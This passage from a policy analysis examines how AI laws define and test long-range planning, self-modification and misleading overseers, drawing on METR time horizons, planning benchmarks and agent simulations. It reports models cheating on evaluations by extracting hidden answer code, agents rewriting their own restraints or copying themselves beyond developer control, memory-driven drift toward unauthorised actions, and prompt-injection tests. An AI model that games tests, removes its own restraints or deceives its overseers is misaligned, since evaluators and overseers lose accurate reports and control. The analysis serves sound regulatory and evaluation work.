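The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", by contrast, is too broad. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough, and the first is behaving contrary to instructions or programming. Only the last, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour, requires harm to humanity. Under a literal reading, the coding assistant has caused a loss-of-control scenario if it edits the wrong file. That breadth does little damage in a programme that collects data, but it would do a great deal in a rule that halted a system after each such event.

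*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from superintelligence, supports the bill but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so an agent could rewrite itself for months in the laboratory without being deployed. The bill does give the Energy Secretary a limited way to get information earlier, because it lets the Secretary request materials from developers and counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer.

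The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would attach far heavier consequences to similar wording. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, but the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

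The sponsors' account of the definition changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied their announcement of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and omits the phrase about easy modification. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks, but the later wording makes that argument much harder.

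It is also unclear whether a system that can resist shutdown would be banned outright or only have that ability removed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also dated 3 September, says the ban extends to systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The summary of the same date says the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which implies that the rest of the system could remain.

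Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's capacity to deceive humans and its capacity to modify its own functions. Without the qualification about human control in S. 2938, the first would cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie, and the second would cover the coding assistant as soon as it could edit its scaffold.

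| Text | Status in October 2026 | What selects a model or system | Treatment of the three capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Intended use; for models, capabilities at the frontier, presumed above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Autonomy and adaptiveness as descriptions, without levels |
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Models with systemic risk under the Act | Names all three as possible sources of risk |
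| California SB 53 | In force | More than $10^{26}$ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Covers evasion of control and deception of the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Starts from compute |
| S. 2938 | Proposed | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Long autonomous operation and self-modification as parts of "superintelligence"; deception as "scheming" |
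| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Comparison with people, or ability to disempower humanity | Would ban deception and self-modification as "precursors" |

### Why the categories resist definition

All three abilities come in degrees. A thermostat does not plan and an agent that finishes a month-long software project does, but no clear point between them marks where planning starts. Laws often handle such cases by choosing a number, as they do with speed limits. Speed is easy to measure because drivers and police officers can read it from a dial. The nearest equivalent for planning is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. This is harder to measure, because an official has to run an expensive set of tests and the result varies with the tasks.

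A definition may also classify a model and the system built on it differently. One that covers only models misses abilities that come from the scaffold, while one that covers only finished systems misses a model that thousands of customers will soon build into agents. The European Commission's chapter applies only to models, but signatories agree to consider the system architecture, other software and inference compute as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that nobody has yet explained what this requires when a model is built into an agent. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which leaves a court to decide whether the coding assistant is one system or several.

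The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" is meant to cover a model before anyone builds an agent from it. But how easy a modification is depends on who makes it, and what is easy for a laboratory with a thousand engineers may be impossible for a hobbyist. It also depends on what outsiders publish. If a stranger posts a better scaffold, a model that nobody has touched could become easy to modify, and its developer would be in breach of a law it obeyed the day before. The EU test of reasonable foresight depends on how likely a modification is, while the American phrase depends on how hard it is. An easy modification may be improbable, and a difficult one may be certain to happen because it is profitable.

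Thresholds based on human performance also shift. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, an expert, or an expert with an AI assistant. Suppose a rule covers systems that can complete projects that take a skilled programmer 40 hours. If programmers start using assistants that halve the time, those projects take 20 hours, and the rule no longer covers a system that could only just complete them, even though the system hasn't changed. The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models has a similar effect, because a model can leave the class when its competitors improve.

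Self-modification also poses its own drafting problem, because legal language about modification usually assumes that a person makes the change. S. 2938, for instance, covers someone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. In its summary of a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the terms to define. A drafter who borrows such language for self-modification has to decide who made a change when an agent wrote the patch and an engineer approved it without reading it.

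### Three definitions and five systems

A first draft of the definitions might stay close to ordinary speech. A system plans if it chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and revises that sequence as events unfold. It modifies itself if its operation changes how it will behave later. It manipulates context if it alters information that it or a person later acts on. The table applies these draft definitions to five familiar kinds of system.

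| System | Planning | Self-modification | Context manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes: it searches lines of play, and searches again after each reply | Yes: it stores positions it has analysed and reuses the results | Yes: each move changes the board on which its opponent acts |
| Recommender retrained nightly | No: it ranks the next items to show | Yes: its choices affect the clicks on which it trains | Yes: it selects what people see |
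| Chatbot that summarises old conversation | No: it answers one message at a time | Yes: the summary affects later answers | Yes: it replaces part of its own context |
| Coding agent with memory | Yes: it works through a task and recovers from failures | Yes: it loads its own notes in later sessions | Yes: it writes notes and status reports |
| Agent that rewrites its scaffold | Yes: it plans and tests its patches | Yes: it changes its own code | Yes: it can change what the scaffold feeds it |

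Thirteen of the fifteen answers are yes, and the chess engine gets the same three answers as the agent that rewrites its own controls. A regulator who used these drafts would review nearly every system.

The drafts also miss some systems they should cover. The first doesn't cover a model sold without tools, although a customer might turn it into a capable agent in an afternoon. A developer could avoid the second by having an engineer click "approve" on every patch. The third doesn't cover an agent that leaves a failed test out of its report, because the agent has altered no information.

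For planning, the repair is to state the degree and the allowed effort as numbers. Let $m$ be a modification, such as a new scaffold, and let $B$ be the most that a tester may spend on it. A system counts as a long-range planner if

$$\max_{m:\ \text{cost}(m)\le B} P(\text{success} \mid m, h) \ \ge\ q$$

where $h$ is the length of the tasks in hours of skilled human work and $q$ is the required success rate. A regulator might set $B$ at ten engineer-days, $h$ at 40 hours and $q$ at 50%. The budget replaces "easily", and it lets the definition cover a model that has no scaffold yet. To stop the human baseline from moving, the tasks' lengths should come from people working without AI tools. In words:

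> A system is capable of long-range planning if, after modifications within the budget, it completes tasks of the stated length at the stated rate, in settings where its designers have not fixed the available actions in advance, and without human direction that affects its course.

The condition about settings excludes the chess engine. The last condition stops a developer from avoiding the definition by having an employee press "continue" every hour during a long task. However, the definition now misses a trading program that chooses only among buying, selling and waiting, even though such a program may plan far ahead and do serious damage. Financial rules are a better way to regulate that program, because broadening the definition to cover it would also bring back the chess engine.

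Self-modification needs a distinction between changes that the system chooses and changes that follow from a fixed routine. It also needs the link to control that S. 2938 supplies:

> A system is capable of self-modification if it can choose and make lasting changes to its weights, scaffold, tools, permissions or standing instructions, or build a successor, and if those changes, alone or together, affect what it can do or what restrains it. A change is the system's own unless a person understood it and had a real opportunity to refuse it.

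The definition excludes the recommender, because the company retrains it on a schedule and the program chooses none of the changes. It also excludes a chatbot whose summary disappears when the conversation ends. The coding agent's memory is a harder case. A note that the tests need an old driver doesn't affect any restraint on the agent, but a note reading "skip the permission check, it slows the build" does, if the scaffold loads notes as instructions. The words "singly or together" cover an agent that changes one harmless line a day until the combined changes are harmful. The final sentence covers an engineer who approves forty patches without reading them, though an official will need records to show what that engineer understood.

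Context manipulation is best left out of the statute as a term, since its three senses call for different rules. The definition of self-modification already covers an agent that lastingly drops one of its own instructions. Attacks by outsiders belong in security requirements. What remains is misleading people, and here the main concern for a review is the people who oversee the system:

> A system is capable of misleading its overseers if, despite their usual checks, it can cause them to believe something false about what it has done or will do, by a false statement, an omission or a change to the records they rely on.

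The words "despite their usual checks" set the threshold in the definition. Any chatbot can write a false sentence, but most reviewers with access to the logs can catch it.

| System | Long-range planning | Self-modification | Misleading overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| Recommender retrained nightly | No | No | No |
| Chatbot that summarises old conversation | Test the model with tools | No | Test, if overseers read the summaries instead of the transcripts |
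| Coding agent with memory | Test | Yes, if notes act as instructions and affect its limits | Test |
| Agent that rewrites its scaffold | Test | Yes, if its patches work | Test |

The repaired definitions separate the five systems, but six cells can still be filled only by testing. This is probably unavoidable, because the results have to come from tests even if more precise wording specifies what to measure and when to stop.

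The recommender's row will bother some readers, because a program that chooses what millions of people see each day can influence them more than any coding agent, and nightly retraining can change its behaviour considerably. A legislator who wants a full review for such programs should add a separate provision for influence over large populations, similar to the EU code's "harmful manipulation", alongside the Act's existing ban on certain manipulative practices. Loosening the definition of self-modification would cover the recommender for the wrong reason and would also cover a great deal of ordinary software.

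### Keeping the definitions current

The values of $B$, $h$ and $q$ will go out of date, so someone must be able to change them. EU law allows the Commission to amend parts of a statute by delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. The Commission can use this power to change the compute threshold in Article 51 and update the criteria in Annex XIII, but it cannot alter the essential elements of the law.

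S. 2938 keeps almost all of that power in Congress. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution goes through the same stages as a bill, so the Secretary could in effect only suggest changes, and the figure of $10^{26}$ could easily stay in the law after it stopped being useful.

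Guidance is quicker because it explains how the regulator reads the law without changing it. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider guidance from the EU's AI Office the most suitable way to settle what developers of the riskiest models must do about agents, because those developers' duties already apply but are vague. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, for example, dealt with the disclaimer problem without reopening the Act. A court may still read the statute differently, so guidance is a poor place to set the numbers.

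A scheduled review requires the regulator to re-examine the definitions even when nothing has gone wrong. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, although only the legislature can adopt them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter proposed regular updates, for example every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases. Two years is a long time to leave a number such as $h$ unchanged, so it would make more sense to review the numbers more often than the wording.

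Delegation makes the law less predictable. A large training run takes months and a great deal of money, so a developer needs to know before starting whether the resulting system will face a full review. The developer can't know this if a regulator can cut $h$ from 40 hours to 20 during training. An agency with this power can also expand its own remit without a vote.

A fixed number offers less certainty than it seems to. The AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ is clear, but the experts who led the drafting assumed that the code's duties would apply to between 5 and 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross the threshold within a few years. They therefore ask the Commission to raise the threshold, speed up challenges to the presumption, consider thresholds based on capability, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Until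 it does one of these things, a mid-sized provider can't be sure what the law requires of it, even though it knows the threshold. The experts also recommend updating the code on a regular schedule because this would make the rules more predictable. Ritchie and colleagues likewise favour a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced development in the UK.

This reply is persuasive when a system that meets the definition has to be tested, since a developer wrongly included loses some weeks and money. It is much weaker when the developer could go to prison, as under the Sanders and Casar bill. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow, and letting an agency revise the meaning of "superintelligence" would expose the bill to that challenge.

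A workable law would put the three definitions and the consequences in the statute, and the values of $B$, $h$ and $q$ in a schedule that the regulator revises each year. New values would apply only to training runs that begin after a notice period. In an emergency the regulator could apply them at once, but only to order a test, and no firm would be penalized for crossing a threshold before it was set.

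## Testing for long-range planning

A rule that covers any system able to finish 40-hour tasks half the time requires a way to measure task length and success rate. The best-known method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon and measured each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

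METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so a task that took people two, four and eight hours counts as a four-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) counts 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

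METR staff next connect the model to a scaffold, adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and then run the model six times on each task in the main suite. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and the staff rescore those. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a curve that relates the system's success to the logarithm of task length. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$, the curve is

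$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. The number $\alpha$ reflects the system's general ability, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for $t$ at the two rates gives the two horizons that METR reports:

$$T_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad T_{80} = T_{50} \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

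An agent with an 8-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent works unattended for eight hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a system may always complete some of them and always fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. All of a system's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. An official who reads that a system succeeds half the time should therefore ask which tasks it always completes.

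### A worked example

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours. The example takes that as exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours. Between those lengths there are $\log_2(16/3.1) \approx 2.37$ doublings, and over them the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0, so

$$\beta \approx \frac{1.39}{2.37} \approx 0.59$$

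An 8-hour task is one doubling shorter than 16 hours, so its log-odds are 0.59 and its predicted success rate is $1/(1+e^{-0.59})$, or about 64%. The same curve gives the other rows of the table.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |

If a law covers systems that "can complete 8-hour tasks", the model is covered if the required success rate is 50% but not if it is 80%. Both readings are natural, so a law that gives the hours without the rate doesn't settle whether the model is covered. The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise its predicted success rate on 8-hour tasks to 67%, still between 50% and 80%.

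The right success rate depends on what the regulator is worried about. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and says nothing about reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He is right in the case of a firm that wants to leave an agent in charge of its accounts. But somebody who wants to misuse an agent can run it several times and keep the attempt that worked. If each attempt had a 64% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of two would succeed 87% of the time. The gain from trying again is smaller in practice, because runs at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, a regulator worried about misuse has reason to choose a low rate.

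Very high success rates are impractical for another reason. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but nobody should rely on that figure because it lies far beyond the two measured points. Testers therefore couldn't apply a 99% threshold, however strict it might look.

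### Few long tasks

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a system, testers need tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and the best systems now complete many of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks are scarcer than short ones, and that the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses.

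METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it includes both an 8-hour and a 40-hour threshold. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR researcher David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". It also notes that the estimate was twice that of the previous leading model, released two months earlier, and that nobody can tell whether the jump was real.

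Nguyen and Fithian's longest tasks were about 30 hours long, so applying a 40-hour threshold would require extending the curve past their data, where they doubt it can be trusted. When they let the curve's shape vary instead of assuming a straight line, tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve was nearly straight outside that range, which is reassuring for an 8-hour threshold, but it could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the data.

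Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting progress, but it matters less to an official applying a threshold, who only needs to know whether a system is above or below it.

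METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. For instance, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks make a 40-hour threshold easier to test, but it would still rest partly on estimates of how long people would take.

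Test results also become outdated as systems improve. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days when it introduced the current suite. Suppose the best systems have a 4-hour horizon and the law's threshold is 16 hours. They would reach the threshold in 14 months at the slower rate and in about six months at the faster one. At the faster rate, an annual test could detect this half a year late.

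### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways, and the table compares the results with two possible legal thresholds.

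| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 8-hour threshold | 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Met, but the interval starts below it | Missed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met | Met, but the interval starts below it |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Met | Met |

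A 40-hour rule would cover the same model under two of the treatments but not under METR's own. None of the treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats at a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed the results for several long tasks, which are the most informative.

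METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An official could ask for better evidence. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so testers can close the loopholes, state the prohibited methods clearly and rerun the affected tasks. If the three values then fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice between them no longer matters. If they still fall on different sides, the report to the official should show all three.

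Getting around a restriction in a long task can also take several well-chosen steps, and a model that manages it has shown some of the planning ability the test was meant to find. Evaluators may therefore want to count a cheating run as a failure when they calculate the time horizon, but still examine it carefully when they judge the model's ability to plan.

### From test tasks to real work

METR designs its tasks to have clear instructions, be scorable by a program, and require no earlier knowledge of the project. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. According to Naam, experts who know a field well may work up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A change to a billing system that takes a contractor ten hours might then take the system's regular maintainer one hour. Lawmakers who refer to "8-hour tasks" in a law should therefore specify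 which kind of worker would take eight hours.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also calculates that estimates extending METR's results to newer models are 33 and 41 times too high for such work.

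Naam has shown that a benchmark horizon poorly predicts what an agent will finish in an office. His ratios are less certain, because they compare extrapolated benchmark scores with the companies' own estimates of how long their tasks would take, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The low success rates in real work are weak evidence of safety, because a person who wants to misuse an agent can choose a project that suits it and write clear instructions. For screening, the benchmark horizon is a reasonable measure of what a system can do in favourable conditions, though it overstates how much the system will get done in unfavourable ones.

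In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. He objects that METR timed a small and, in his view, biased sample of people, and he points to several differences between the tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. None of the original tasks involved other agents, and few punished mistakes or required careful use of a limited resource. The last two omissions matter a great deal for planning because an agent that can undo every mistake has little need to think ahead.

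### Planning or persistence

An agent can complete a long task without planning by trying things until something works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an agent that can make ten independent attempts will succeed $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of the time. METR reduces one form of this problem by treating a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a repeated one-hour task, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, but an agent that keeps trying may still complete such a task by trial and error.

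To help separate planning from persistence, testers can run the same model in a second scaffold that starts afresh after each failure, keeps no notes and has the same total computing budget. If it does as well as the full agent, the task rewards persistence. If the full agent does much better, it is benefiting from something it carries between steps, either a plan or at least a memory of what failed. Further tests can look for three habits that distinguish planning: breaking a goal into parts that fit together, accepting a disadvantage now for a benefit later, and changing the plan when circumstances change.

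Computer scientists have long used stacking puzzles to test whether a system can break a goal into parts. In one of them, block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A system that handles the two parts of this goal one at a time wastes moves. If it puts B on C first, A is stuck under both. If it frees A and puts it on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. The efficient solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Testers can count the moves beyond those three to tell whether the system accounted for how the parts interact or only reached the goal eventually.

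PlanBench, a set of such tests that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, also checks whether a system can recognise a faulty plan and repair one after an unexpected event. A variant disguises the puzzle by giving the actions unrelated names without changing the rules. In 2024 OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. Current models may well do better on both, but comparing the two scores is still useful. Changing the names should have little effect on the score of a system that works out consequences from the rules, but should greatly lower the score of one that remembers similar puzzles.

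Testers can check whether a system weighs early effort against later savings by changing only the amount of work ahead. Suppose a coding assistant must update a batch of files under a limit on its actions. It can edit each file by hand in three actions, or spend 60 actions building a conversion tool that then handles each file in one. For $n$ files, editing by hand takes $3n$ actions and using the tool takes $60+n$, which are equal at 30 files. An assistant that looks ahead should edit by hand when it has 15 files and build the tool when it has 120. One that always builds the tool, or never does, is following a habit. A model's training data will include this common programming trade-off, so testers should also use unfamiliar settings where the methods take unusual numbers of actions.

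To test replanning, the tester disrupts the task partway through. During a database migration, for example, the tester might remove a column that the remaining steps need. A good planner keeps the finished work and revises the steps that relied on the column. An agent that is merely persistent repeats the failed step or restarts the migration, and a tight limit on actions stops it from succeeding that way. Some runs should include a change that is irrelevant to the task, to detect agents that rewrite their plans after any surprise. An agent that succeeds in 80% of undisturbed runs and 60% of disturbed ones has kept three quarters of its performance, and testers can compare this figure between systems.

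Regulators can learn more about planning from these small tests than from a time horizon, but none of the tests measures how far ahead a system can plan in practice. An agent that can solve a twenty-move puzzle may still lose track of a project in the second week.

### Long simulations

Business simulations run long enough to test long-range planning. In Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and waits days for deliveries. Each decision is easy, but it is hard to keep making sensible ones over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens, far more than the model can hold in its context at once.

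The early results were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best performer, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but it ended its worst run with less than it started with. Agents forgot orders, or wrongly assumed that goods had arrived and never recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Scores have risen a good deal since. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in a second version that lasts a simulated year.

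The records of the run are better evidence of planning than the final balance. They show whether the agent orders before the shelves are empty, whether it allows for delivery times, and what it does when a supplier closes. The balance also reflects bargaining skill and arithmetic, and an agent that finds one profitable routine can repeat it all year. In the simulation, an agent can't recover money it spends on the wrong stock, and METR's tasks mostly lack losses of this kind.

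The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network for a similar purpose. An agent has to carry out a 32-step attack in which many steps depend on what it gained earlier. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

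The result for Claude Mythos Preview roughly agrees with its time horizon. The curve in the worked example predicts a success rate of about 45% on a 20-hour task, and three successes in ten attempts is consistent with that rate, given the small sample. The agreement is some evidence for the time horizon estimate because the institute built its test separately.

Completion counts can nevertheless exaggerate differences between systems. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% completion rate would require a success rate of about 96% at each step. Raising that to 98% would increase the completion rate to 52%. A small gain in reliability could therefore look like a large improvement in planning, so the average number of steps completed and the points at which runs stop should accompany the count. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set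 off an alarm in a real company. Because an agent can succeed without avoiding detection, the test shows that it can sustain a long sequence of dependent actions but does not show how carefully it would have to plan against an opponent.

### Evidence from inside the model

All of these tests infer planning from behaviour. Interpretability research offers more direct evidence because it studies what happens inside a trained network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Language models produce text one word or piece of a word at a time, so the model might have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

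In one test for planning, researchers gave a language model a first line ending in "grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They looked at the model's features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to particular ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme. Over 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time.

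The interventions make this strong evidence. An active feature might have been an association that didn't affect the output, but changing it changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. A developer can therefore no longer argue that its model cannot plan because it only predicts the next word. Carlsmith noted in 2021 that it may be hard to tell whether a system is planning, but the researchers were able to tell for one short task in one model.

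A regulator can't base a threshold on this experiment. The model planned a few words ahead, and nothing in the experiment links that to planning a week-long project. An agent on a long project keeps much of its plan in notes and messages that pass through the model many times, so the network may never hold the whole plan at once. Failing to find planning features is also weak evidence that a model doesn't plan, because the researchers reported that their methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outside testers would also need access to the model's internal workings, which developers seldom give.

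The most practical use of examining a model's internals is to settle doubts about a particular test. If a coding assistant builds a conversion tool only when it has many files to convert, researchers with access could check whether the number of files remaining affects that choice inside the network. They could also check whether changing the model's internal estimate of that number reverses the choice. If both were true, that would be good evidence that the assistant was taking future work into account. Until such checks are routine, officials have to judge planning from what agents do when mistakes have serious consequences and circumstances change.

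## Testing for self-modification

Planning tests assume that the agent stays the same throughout a run. An agent that can modify itself may break that assumption, so testers need to find out whether it can do so successfully and how it behaves afterwards. What they should look for depends on which part of the system changes.

| What changes | Access the system needs | Trace it leaves | Test that finds it |
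|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Write access to notes that later sessions load | New or altered entries, if something outside the agent keeps the old ones | The same requests with an empty memory and a full one |
| Scaffold and tools | Write access to the agent's code, settings or tool library | Differences between saved versions of the files | An attempt to improve the scaffold, scored on unseen tasks |
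| The system's own weights | The weights and a way to train them further (fine-tuning) | A new weights file and a record of the training job | A full set of tests before and after the update |
| A successor | Research code, data and a large computing budget | Experiment logs, code changes and computing bills | Research-engineering tasks, and measures of the developer's pace |
| Copies of itself | Its weights, or its scaffold and a key to the model, plus a machine elsewhere | File transfers, new accounts and new cloud charges | Staged tasks for each step of copying |

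Copying differs from other forms of self-modification because a copy works exactly as the original does. But a copy on a machine that the developer doesn't control is as free of its restraints as an agent that has deleted them from its scaffold.

### Memory

Testers need to know whether an agent's stored experience makes it behave worse. There is little point in testing whether the agent can change its own memory, since any agent that keeps notes can do so.

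*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 11 models for "mis-evolution", a gradual drift in behaviour as an agent accumulates memories and tools. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions with the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. For instance, if refunds had received good ratings, a customer service agent might offer one that nobody had authorised. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each response was unsafe. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models.

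| Field | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a safety warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The results behind these averages varied widely by model and setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 0% to 100% in customer service. The warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but none in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the warning than without it.

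These figures rest on only about ten cases per model in each field. The testers also designed the histories, so the results show how strongly a bad history can sway a model, but not how often ordinary work would produce one. An official can get a better idea of how often that happens by taking the memory of an agent that has been in use for some months and running the same requests with and without it.

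Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result from OpenClaw, the open-source agent that can edit the files containing its standing instructions. They let OpenClaw agents use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The more capable models rewrote their instruction files in response to what they read, while weaker ones left the files alone. Agents that began with strict security instructions made far fewer changes. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injection attacks on each. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model, from 7 to 4 for another, and by one for each of the other two.

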